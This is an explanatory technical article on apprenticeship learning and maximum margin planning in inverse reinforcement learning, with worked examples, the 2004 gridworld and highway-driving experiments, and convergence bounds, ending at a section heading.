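# Apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning: how margin methods choose a reward function from demonstrations, and where they fail

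## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, somebody drives a car or steers a robot across a field, and the algorithm searches for a reward under which that behaviour would have been sensible. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Control engineers often use an older name for it, inverse optimal control.

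Many reward functions explain any demonstration, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them. Two methods from the 2000s use a margin, a gap by which the demonstrated behaviour must score better than its alternatives. They are apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng presented in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006.

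### Why learn a reward at all

Abbeel and Ng's motivating example is highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs a number for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the numbers, even though they could both drive. In practice, engineers guess a reward, watch what the robot does, and adjust the guess until the behaviour looks right. The course notes *An Invitation to Imitation* describe the same problem in robot navigation, where programmers hand-build the function that turns sensor readings into a cost for crossing each piece of ground. Demonstrating the behaviour is much easier, and is also how people teach teenagers to drive.

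Behavioural cloning copies the driver without inferring a reward. It treats each recorded state as an example, labels it with the action the driver took, and trains a classifier to predict the action. Cevher's (2025) EPFL lectures show that the guarantee for a cloned policy holds only on the states the demonstrator tends to visit, and that the bound on the reward it loses grows with the square of the planning horizon. A small error takes the car somewhere the driver never went, where the classifier has no examples, and further errors follow. If the effects of actions on the state are known, Cevher adds, the bound grows only linearly with the horizon. Reward-learning methods usually assume this knowledge, so some of their advantage over cloning may come from it rather than from inferring a reward.

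The other argument for inferring a reward is that a planner can use it to work out behaviour for a map or traffic pattern that no demonstration covered. Recorded actions are harder to transfer. Abbeel and Ng mention earlier work in which a robot arm followed a demonstrated path under a reward that penalised any deviation from it. That works for an arm repeating one motion, but not for driving on a highway, where the traffic is different each time.

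### States, policies and feature expectations

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $R(s)$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

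The rest of this section uses a toy road with three states: a lane, a verge and a slip road where the car starts. From any state the driver can steer to the lane or the verge, and the car arrives in one step, so it never returns to the slip road. The demonstrator always steers to the lane. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

Both margin methods assume that the reward is linear in features, which are measured properties of a state such as "in the middle lane" or "touching another car". Write $f(s)$ for the list of feature values in state $s$ and $w$ for a list of weights, so that $R(s) = w \cdot f(s)$. The designer supplies $f$ and the algorithm looks for $w$. The value of a policy $\pi$ then simplifies:

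$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$
$$= E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot f(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$
$$= w\cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation. A policy's value under any reward of this form therefore depends only on $w$ and this short vector, however complicated the policy is, and two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good for every $w$. To estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, one sums the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averages over trajectories.

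*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) describes a policy in finer detail through its visitation counts $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it passes through state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The policy's value is the sum of reward times count over all state-action pairs, and its feature expectations are the sum of features times count. The total count for a state must equal the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow into it. Any non-negative counts that satisfy this constraint are the visitation counts of some policy, and dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers that policy's action probabilities.

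On the toy road, the demonstrator makes one visit to the slip road, then $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ discounted visits to the lane and none to the verge. With one feature per state, the demonstrator has $\mu = (1, 9, 0)$. A driver who always steers to the verge has $\mu = (1, 0, 9)$. Under the weights $(0, 1, -1)$, the two drivers' values are 9 and −9.

### Too many rewards fit

Now suppose $w = (0,0,0)$. Every policy then has value zero, so the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. This holds in every MDP, so a method that requires only a reward under which the demonstration is optimal can return the zero reward and be formally correct.

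Ruling out zero does not help much, because multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\psi$ is any function of the state (Cevher, 2020, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\psi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. (Cevher's slide allows any nonzero multiplier, but it has to be positive, since a negative one makes the best policy the worst.) Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, a point they trace to Russell in 1998, so recording more of the same driving won't remove it.

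The candidate rewards all lead to the same behaviour on the original road, but they can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Take two rewards for the toy road, listed in the order slip road, lane, verge: $(0, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$. Both make steering to the lane optimal. Now suppose the lane is closed and the car may wait on the slip road. Under $(0,1,-1)$ it should wait, but under $(-1,1,0)$ it should drive onto the verge. The demonstration gives no basis for choosing between the two rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still treat this ambiguity as the obstacle to carrying behaviour into new environments, and argue that without further information some criterion has to select the policy. The ambiguity matters here because transfer to new environments was half of the case for learning rewards.

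### Ng and Russell's condition and their linear program

Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Suppose the state space is finite and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ everywhere. The policy is optimal if, in every state, taking $a_1$ now and following the policy afterwards is at least as good as taking some other action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Each of these two totals begins with $R(s)$, the reward for being in the present state. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spells out in lecture slides, that term does not depend on the action and drops out of the comparison. What remains is the value of wherever each action leads:

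$$P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V \quad\text{for every other action } a,$$

where $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under $a$ and $V$ lists the policy's value from each state. Because $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, one can solve for it as $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Substituting gives the condition

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

Each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one inequality, which is linear in $R$. On the toy road, all three inequalities reduce to the condition that the lane's reward is at least the verge's. The slip road's reward does not appear because the driver passes through that road once whatever he does.

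Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the condition geometrically. The coefficients of each inequality define a point, and a reward $R$ fits if the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to $R$ has all of these points on one side or on the surface itself. They distinguish three cases: no such surface exists, so only the zero reward fits; surfaces exist but always touch a point, so the demonstrator's action ties with another in some state; or infinitely many surfaces touch none of the points, and some reward makes the demonstrated action strictly best in every state. Taken literally, the first case cannot occur, because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every inequality with equality, whatever the policy. The useful distinction is between policies that some reward makes strictly best and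 policies that can only tie for best.

To pick one reward from the set, Ng and Russell proposed a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. In Komanduru and Honorio's restatement it reads

$$\max_R\ \sum_s \min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s))(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

where $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$. The optimality condition is a constraint, and so is a cap on the size of each reward. The bracket measures how far the demonstrated action beats an alternative in state $s$; the minimum picks out the next-best action; the sum adds these gaps over states. Without the cap one could multiply $R$ by a thousand and enlarge the gaps a thousandfold. The last term penalises large rewards and tends to leave most states with none, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018)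 shows the estimated reward becoming simpler as the coefficient $\lambda$ rises.

With the cap at 1, the toy road's objective is three times the difference between the lane's reward and the verge's, minus the penalty. For $\lambda$ below 3, the solution is $(0, 1, -1)$. The penalty sets the slip road's reward to zero because that reward did not help explain the driving. For $\lambda$ above 3, the solution is the degenerate $(0,0,0)$ again. The solution therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the demonstration does not determine.

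Ng and Russell call their criteria heuristics, which seems apt. A wide gap to the next-best action makes a reward easy to distinguish from zero, but it isn't evidence that the demonstrator's preferences were so clear-cut. A driver may be almost indifferent between two lanes, and the program will still return the reward that makes the choice look as decisive as the constraints allow.

The program also has a technical weakness. Because it maximises the sum of the gaps, it can accept a gap of zero in one state in exchange for large gaps in others, and a small error in the estimated transition probabilities may then make another action better than the demonstrated one in that state. Komanduru and Honorio tested a variant that requires a gap of at least 1 in every state and, subject to that, makes the rewards as small as possible. They generated thirty random MDPs with five states and five actions,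 and thirty with seven of each, estimated the transitions from samples, and checked whether the resulting reward still made the demonstrated policy optimal under the true transitions. With enough samples, their variant succeeded almost every time, and the original program succeeded far less often. The problems were tiny, with a discount factor of 0.1, so rewards beyond the next step hardly counted, and Komanduru and Honorio had chosen them so that a strict gap was possible. Still, the comparison favours requiring a gap in every state over maximising the total.

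### The margin of a support vector machine

That variant is a form of support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s. A support vector machine separates two groups of points with the line (in higher dimensions, the flat surface) that leaves the widest empty strip between the groups, and both margin methods borrow this idea.

With two features, each policy is a point on a plane whose coordinates are its feature expectations. Suppose the demonstrator is at $(4, 4)$ and two other policies are at $(1, 4)$ and $(4, 0)$. A weight vector of length 1 is a direction on this plane, and a policy's value is how far along that direction its point lies. Weights $(1, 0)$ reward only the first feature, so the demonstrator beats the policy at $(1, 4)$ by 3 but ties with the one at $(4, 0)$, and the smaller gap is zero. With weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ the gaps are 1.8 and 3.2. The maximum margin solution is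 $(0.8, 0.6)$, where both gaps are 2.4, because any other direction makes the smaller gap less than 2.4. It defines an empty strip 2.4 wide, with the demonstrator on one edge, the two alternatives on the other, and the separating line down the middle.

A further policy at $(0, 1)$ would change nothing, because it already trails by 5 and only the nearest competitors determine the strip. Fixing the gap at 1 and finding the shortest weight vector that achieves it gives the same direction, here $(0.8, 0.6)$ divided by 2.4. Abbeel and Ng bound the length of $w$ and maximise the gap, labelling the demonstrator's feature expectations +1 and those of other policies −1. Maximum margin planning keeps the weights short and makes the gap a requirement. If the demonstrator's point lies among the others, no direction puts it ahead of them all, and a method has to tolerate some failure.

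An MDP has too many policies to plot, so both methods rely on a solver that finds the best policy or path for any proposed weights, since that is the competitor most likely to matter. For Abbeel and Ng's procedure, the user supplies a reinforcement learning algorithm as the solver, a model or simulator, a list of features, and trajectories of the demonstrator. If the features describe only states, the trajectories need not record actions. Maximum margin planning needs features of each map, a planner, demonstrated paths, and a measure of how bad it is to stray from a path. These requirements are similar, but Syed and colleagues point out that the methods have different aims. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich wanted policies similar to the demonstrator's, whereas an apprentice in Abbeel and Ng's sense may behave quite differently as long as it scores as well.

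In either case, the designer has to supply the features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the features can express any reward, but, as Syed and colleagues observe, the learner then starts with essentially no information about which policies are better than others. A short list of features builds in the designer's view of what could matter to the demonstrator, and the learned reward gives no weight to anything missing from the list.

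## Running Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning procedure

Abbeel and Ng's procedure does not depend on finding the demonstrator's reward. It looks for a policy that would score about as well as the demonstrator under any reward that is linear in the features. Because a policy's value is $w\cdot\mu$, matching the demonstrator's feature expectations is enough, and a near match costs little. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's feature expectations and $w^*$ for the unknown true weights, and suppose a policy $\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$. Then

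$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which implies that $w^*$ has length at most 1.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, express the same aim as a min-max problem. Each policy is judged under the reward in the allowed class that makes it fall furthest short of the demonstrator, and the solution is the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. Checking every policy is impractical in all but small MDPs, so Abbeel and Ng's procedure builds a short list, calling a planner once for each policy on it.

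### The six steps

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, that make the demonstrator's smallest advantage over the policies found so far as large as possible. Call this advantage $t$.
3. If $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise set the reward to $w\cdot f(s)$ and solve for the best policy.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, either exactly or by averaging over simulated runs.
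6. Add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic program:

$$\max_{t,\,w}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu_j+t\ \text{ for every policy } j \text{ on the list},\qquad \|w\|_2\le 1.$$

Each policy on the list contributes one constraint. The limit on the length of $w$ is quadratic, so the problem can be solved with a general quadratic solver or support vector machine software, but not with a linear programming solver like the one Ng and Russell used. This is the same calculation that found the widest strip between the demonstrator's point and two others in the previous section, except that the list of other points now grows by one each round.

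The loop makes progress because the planner in step 4 returns the best policy under the current weights $w$. That policy scores at least as well as the demonstrator, so once it is on the list, the demonstrator has no advantage under $w$ and step 2 has to find different weights.

A wide margin here means that no policy or mixture of policies on the list yet resembles the demonstrator, whereas in a support vector machine a wide margin is desirable. The run succeeds when the margin is close to zero, so *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the procedure as minimising the margin, although step 2 alone maximises it.

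### Three policies worked by hand

Consider an example MDP with two features and three policies. Policy A has feature expectations $(1,0)$, B has $(0,1)$ and C has $(0,0)$. The demonstrator's feature expectations are $(0.6,0.4)$. The procedure starts from C, with a very small tolerance $\epsilon$.

In the first round C is the only competitor, and the demonstrator's advantage over it is $0.6w_1+0.4w_2$. The weights of length 1 that maximize this advantage point from C to the demonstrator, which gives $w=(0.83,0.55)$ and $t=0.721$. Under these weights A scores 0.83, B scores 0.55 and C scores 0, so the planner returns A.

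In the second round, the advantage over C is still $0.6w_1+0.4w_2$, and the advantage over A is $-0.4w_1+0.4w_2$. A positive $w_1$ reduces the advantage over A and a negative $w_1$ reduces the advantage over C, so the best choice is $w=(0,1)$, where both advantages are 0.4. The planner now returns B, which scores 1 while A and C score 0.

In the third round, the advantage is $0.4(w_2-w_1)$ over A and $0.6(w_1-w_2)$ over B. These cannot both be positive, so the largest $t$ is zero and the run stops. The demonstrator's point lies on the line between A and B, since $0.6\,(1,0)+0.4\,(0,1)=(0.6,0.4)$, so a policy that follows A on 60% of occasions and B on the other 40% matches the demonstrator's point exactly.

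### Replacing the quadratic program with a projection

The margin of 0.4 in the second round is also the distance from the demonstrator to the nearest mixture of C and A. These mixtures cover the line segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the one nearest the demonstrator is $(0.6,0)$. The weights point from that mixture towards the demonstrator. The same is true in step 2 whenever the margin is positive, and Abbeel and Ng's second version of the procedure uses this to avoid a quadratic solver.

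The projection version keeps one running point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu_0$. When the planner returns a policy with feature expectations $\mu_{\text{new}}$, the running point moves part of the way towards it:

$$\bar\mu\ \leftarrow\ \bar\mu+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{new}}-\bar\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_{\text{new}}-\bar\mu)}.$$

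This is the point closest to the demonstrator's $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$. The next weights are $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, and $t$ is the length of $w$.

On the three policies, the first two rounds go as before. The running point moves from C to $(0.6,0)$ and the planner returns B. The step from $(0.6,0)$ to B is $(-0.6,1)$, so $\alpha=0.4/1.36=0.294$ and the running point moves to $(0.424,0.294)$, which is still a distance of 0.206 from the demonstrator. At this stage the max-margin version would search every mixture of A, B and C and match the demonstrator exactly, but the projection version searches only the line between its running point and B. Its new weights are $(0.18,0.11)$, and the planner returns A, which it had already found.

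| Round | Max-margin: $t$ | Planner returns | Projection: $t$ | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | A | 0.721 | A |
| 2 | 0.400 | B | 0.400 | B |
| 3 | 0 | (stops) | 0.206 | A |
| 4 | | | 0.175 | B |
| 5 | | | 0.154 | A |
| 6 | | | 0.139 | B |

The projection version keeps alternating between A and B, and at this pace it needs more than a thousand rounds to get within 0.01. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. They show that the projection version is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function over a convex set. At each step the method solves a problem with a linear objective, here ordinary planning with a known reward, and moves part of the way towards the solution. It converges quickly when the target lies well inside the set. But if the demonstrator is optimal under some reward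 and the feature expectations are exact, the target lies on the boundary. Here that boundary is the edge between A and B, and the running point zigzags towards it.

Zahavy and colleagues also record, at each update, which mixture of policies the running point represents. At the start of round 4 it is 52% A, with the rest split almost evenly between B and C. Policy C was only the arbitrary starting point and doesn't belong in the answer, but each update leaves its share at least $1-\alpha$ times its previous size, and $\alpha$ is getting smaller. Their faster variant takes weight off such policies directly. They also keep $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 when feature expectations are estimated, because an average over a few recorded trajectories can fall outside the region that any mixture can reach, and without this limit the running point would stop being a mixture of policies.

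### Choosing a policy at the end

When the loop stops, the user has a list of policies but needs a single one to run. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to get it.

A designer can look through the list and pick a policy whose behaviour is acceptable. The stopping test guarantees that, for every weight vector of length at most 1, some policy on the list scores no more than $\epsilon$ below the demonstrator. In the worked example, A scores 1 against the demonstrator's 0.6 if only the first feature matters, and B scores 1 against 0.4 if only the second does. If both features are harmful, C does best by avoiding them. The guarantee does not identify the right policy, because that depends on the true weights. Picking A when only the second feature matters gives a score of zero. The designer's judgement therefore supplies information about the reward that the procedure did not extract from the demonstration.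 With $k$ features, the designer needs to consider at most $k+1$ policies, because some subset of that size or smaller carries the same guarantee.

The alternative needs no human. One more quadratic program finds the mixture of listed policies whose feature expectations lie closest to the demonstrator's:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\mu_E-\sum_j\lambda_j\mu_j\Big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_j\lambda_j=1.$$

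The mixture policy draws policy $j$ with probability $\lambda_j$ at the start and then follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the weighted average of those of the component policies. The stopping test ensures that this average is within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$, so the inequality at the beginning of this section applies. The projection version doesn't need the program for finding the weights if the mixture is recorded as the algorithm runs, as Zahavy and colleagues do.

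A policy picked from the list may do much better than the demonstrator, or much worse if the designer picks badly, whereas the mixture does neither. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the mixture's guarantee prevents the apprentice from doing much better than the demonstrator as well as much worse. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, goes further, claiming that Abbeel and Ng's framework can never outperform the expert. That is true of an exact mixture, but in the example A outscores the demonstrator whenever only the first feature counts.

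A mixture can also match the demonstrator's totals while behaving quite unlike the demonstrator. On the toy road with its slip road, lane and verge, a driver who steers to the lane with probability 0.6 and to the verge with probability 0.4 at every step has feature expectations $(1, 5.4, 3.6)$. A 60/40 mixture of a driver who always takes the lane and one who always takes the verge has the same feature expectations, so any reward built from those three features gives both the same expected return. Yet the original driver weaves between lane and verge on every trip, while each of the mixture's trips is spent wholly in one or the other.

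Syed and colleagues object to mixtures on other grounds. A single policy that depends only on the present state is simpler to describe, and its behaviour is more natural. They show how to convert one into the other by averaging the components' visitation counts $x_j(s,a)$ and reading the action probabilities off the result:

$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j\,x_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j\lambda_j\,x_j(s,a')}.$$

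The averaged counts still satisfy the flow constraint from the previous section, so they are the counts of a single policy whose value equals the mixture's under every reward. On the toy road, the lane and the verge are each used by only one of the two drivers. The converted policy therefore chooses between them 60/40 at the slip road and then stays on the one it chose. It behaves exactly as the mixture did, so it doesn't restore the weaving.

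### The weights are a by-product

In the worked example, any reward that explains the demonstrator must score the point $(0.6,0.4)$ at least as high as A and B. This requires $w_2\ge w_1$ for A and $w_1\ge w_2$ for B. The only nonzero weights that make the demonstrator optimal are therefore equal and positive, and they make A and B optimal as well.

The procedure never planned with equal weights. Under its first weights, $(0.83,0.55)$, A scores 0.83 and the demonstrator 0.72. Under its second, $(0,1)$, B scores 1 and the demonstrator 0.4. Equal weights solve the quadratic program in the third round, but so does the zero vector, and a solver may return either. The projection version's weights alternate between favouring A and favouring B for as long as it runs. The reward from a particular round therefore reflects the state of the search rather than the demonstrator's aim. Abbeel and Ng state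 that their procedure need not recover the true reward and that the guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

The weights also depend on the units in which the designer measures the features. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that the procedure requires precise knowledge of the features, including their correct scales. If the designer in the worked example counts the second feature in half-units, all its values double, which puts B at $(0,2)$ and the demonstrator at $(0.6,0.8)$. The first weights become $(0.6,0.8)$, under which B scores 1.6 and A only 0.6, so the planner returns B before A. In the old units these weights value the second feature at 2.7 times the first, where the original run valued it at two-thirds, although the demonstrator's behaviour is the same. The run still ends with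 the 60/40 mixture, because an exact match is exact in any units. The units do matter when a run stops short of an exact match, because $\epsilon$ is a distance and changing the units changes which errors fall within it.

Arbital's essay suggests that step 2 is better described as producing a classifier that separates the demonstrator from every policy found so far. Step 4 then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as the demonstrator, which works as long as the planner can eventually produce one. In the essay's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learning agent cannot manage to do the same. Collecting stars becomes the best way to tell the two apart, so the "reward" is for stars, whether or not the human cared about them. An agent that trains on this reward may finish with very few points, even if it could have equalled the human's score.

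Junca and Leiva add a prior guess at the costs and penalise departures from it. Their formulation reduces to Abbeel and Ng's when the penalty is zero. The min-max problem then specifies good behaviour for the apprentice but does not favour a plausible cost function over an implausible one.

### The gridworld experiments of 2004

Abbeel and Ng first tested the procedure on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of the time its action failed and it moved at random. They divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave the learner one feature per region, indicating whether the agent was in it. Each region's true weight was zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for this hidden reward, with a discount factor of 0.99.

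Abbeel and Ng ran both versions for 30 iterations with the demonstrator's exact feature expectations and averaged the distance $t$ over 40 runs. The two converged at similar speeds, and the projection version did slightly better, although it fell far behind in the worked example. Given the same list of policies, the max-margin version is always at least as close to the demonstrator, because it considers every mixture of them. But the two versions use different weights, so their planners return different policies and the lists soon diverge. The worked example is also unusually small, with only three policies, and the max-margin version finds them all within two rounds.

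Their second comparison measured how many demonstrated trajectories the learner needs. They set the procedure against three ways of imitating the demonstrator directly:

- The first repeats the demonstrator's action in any cell where it has seen one and acts at random elsewhere.
- The second uses a single set of action probabilities for each region, equal to the frequencies with which the demonstrator took each action there.
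- The third always takes the demonstrator's most frequent action in the region.

The experiment varied the number of trajectories from one to 100,000. Apprenticeship learning came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few, far fewer than any of the imitators needed, and it needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng told it in advance which regions had non-zero rewards. With few trajectories, the two imitators with one rule per region beat the first imitator because they generalise from cell to cell, but they never reached the demonstrator's level because a single rule for 256 cells is too crude to express the optimal route.

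The test favoured the procedure in several ways. The true reward was exactly linear in the features the procedure received. Its planner solved the MDP exactly, using transition probabilities that it did not have to learn from the demonstrations and that the imitators did not use. The scoring was also generous, because Abbeel and Ng reported the value of the best policy on the final list, and identifying that policy requires either the true reward or a designer who is very good at judging policies by inspection. The experiment does show that a learner with a correct model and 64 sensible features can manage with very little demonstration data.

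### Five driving styles

The second experiment used a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Because it could not slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features indicated the car's lane, counting the two off-road strips, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane in whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision.

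One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver kept to the right lane but went off the road to avoid cars in it. The "right lane nasty" driver drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle lane and hit any cars in the way. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the procedure for 30 iterations, solving a discretised version of the problem each time, and then chose a policy by inspection.

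The table gives their figures for three of the styles. Each driver's lane entries add up to 100%, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 20.3% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| | Learned policy | 0.01% | 0.04% | 9.0% | 22.9% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
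| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 11.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 0% |
| | Learned policy | 13.3% | 0% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 57.6% | 0% |
| | Weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nasty | Demonstrator | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| | Learned policy | 5.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
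| | Weight | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |

The learned "nasty" car aimed for other cars and hit them slightly more often than the human had. It also spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the human's 47%. The theory allows a gap this large because the close match holds for the mixture of policies, and Abbeel and Ng had picked a single policy.

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but note that their theory doesn't guarantee anything about them. Collisions get a negative weight in the nice style and a large positive one in the nasty style. The finer details are less reliable. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the middle lane's weight is only 0.0001 higher. The "right lane nasty" driver normally drove off the road, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the off-road strip. The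 learned car still spends 73% of its time off the road, presumably because of the distance features, most of which Abbeel and Ng left out of their table. In the "middle lane" style, where the driver was supposed to ignore other cars, collisions have a positive weight of 0.0094.

In the highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng could not report how well the learned policies scored on the true reward, because no numerical reward had been specified. A person had acted out a description such as "hit as many other cars as possible". In the gridworld, they had generated a reward and computed the demonstrator's behaviour from it. For the highway, they relied on feature expectations, estimated for the demonstrator from a single two-minute drive, and on watching the results. They concluded that the procedure qualitatively reproduced every style, but a person who knew what each style should look like had picked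 every policy they judged.

Syed and Schapire later ran the projection version in a similar simulator and counted incidents. When the demonstrator drove fast and did not care about collisions, the demonstrator and the apprentice each had 1.1 collisions per second. When the demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road, each had 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road incidents per second.

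## How many iterations and demonstrations are needed, and faster versions

When Abbeel and Ng's procedure stops, the feature expectations of its mixture policy are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The bound on dot products from the previous section (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality) then implies that the policy's value is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's under every allowed reward.

If the absolute reward weights sum to at most 1, the reward the learner loses relative to the demonstrator cannot exceed its largest error on any single feature. This bound is tighter than the Euclidean distance between the two. For example, a learner that is off by 0.01 on each of 64 features is at a distance of 0.08 from the demonstrator, but it loses at most 0.01 under any allowed reward. The published guarantees use the distance, which is one reason they require far more iterations and demonstrations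 than the experiments needed.

### How the distance shrinks

Let $e=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ be the arrow from the running point to the demonstrator, and $v=\mu_{\text{new}}-\bar\mu$ the arrow to the planner's new policy. The planner maximised the score under the weights $e$, and it could have chosen the demonstrator's policy, so $e\cdot v\ge e\cdot e$. The new policy therefore lies at least as far in the direction of $e$ as the demonstrator does. Moving to the nearest point on the line towards it leaves a squared distance of

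$$\|e\|^2-\frac{(e\cdot v)^2}{\|v\|^2}\ \le\ \|e\|^2\Big(1-\frac{\|e\|^2}{D^2}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. With $k$ features between 0 and 1, each discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $D$ is at most $\sqrt k/(1-\gamma)$. The max-margin version searches all mixtures of the listed policies, so from the same running point it gets at least as close.

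Abbeel and Ng's appendix proves a similar inequality by a slightly longer route. (Their one-step lemma has $k$ where the correct length is $\sqrt k$, but the rest of the proof uses $\sqrt k$.) From it they derive their first theorem, that both versions stop after at most

$$O\Big(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\Big)$$

rounds. The number of states does not appear. A larger MDP makes each call to the planner slower, but the bound on the number of calls stays the same.

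Multiplying feature expectations by $1-\gamma$ puts each one between 0 and 1. A normalised error is an error measured on this scale. With 64 features and a normalised error of 0.1, the inequality behind the theorem gives a bound of about 56,000 rounds. In the gridworld, 30 rounds brought the normalised distance below 0.04.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the logarithm. Abbeel and Ng use the slowest rate of shrinkage, the one at distance $\epsilon$, for every round. If we use each round's own rate instead, the inequality above implies that $1/\|e\|^2$ grows by at least $1/D^2$ per round. The distance after $n$ rounds is then at most $D/\sqrt n$, so 6,400 rounds are enough. Zahavy and colleagues removed the same logarithm by applying known results on the Frank-Wolfe method.

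The gridworld's features account for more of it, because the agent is in exactly one region at a time. The 64 normalised totals therefore sum to 1, and two policies can be at most $\sqrt2$ apart, whereas the general bound allows 8. With $D = \sqrt2$, 200 rounds are enough.

### How many demonstrations the theorem asks for

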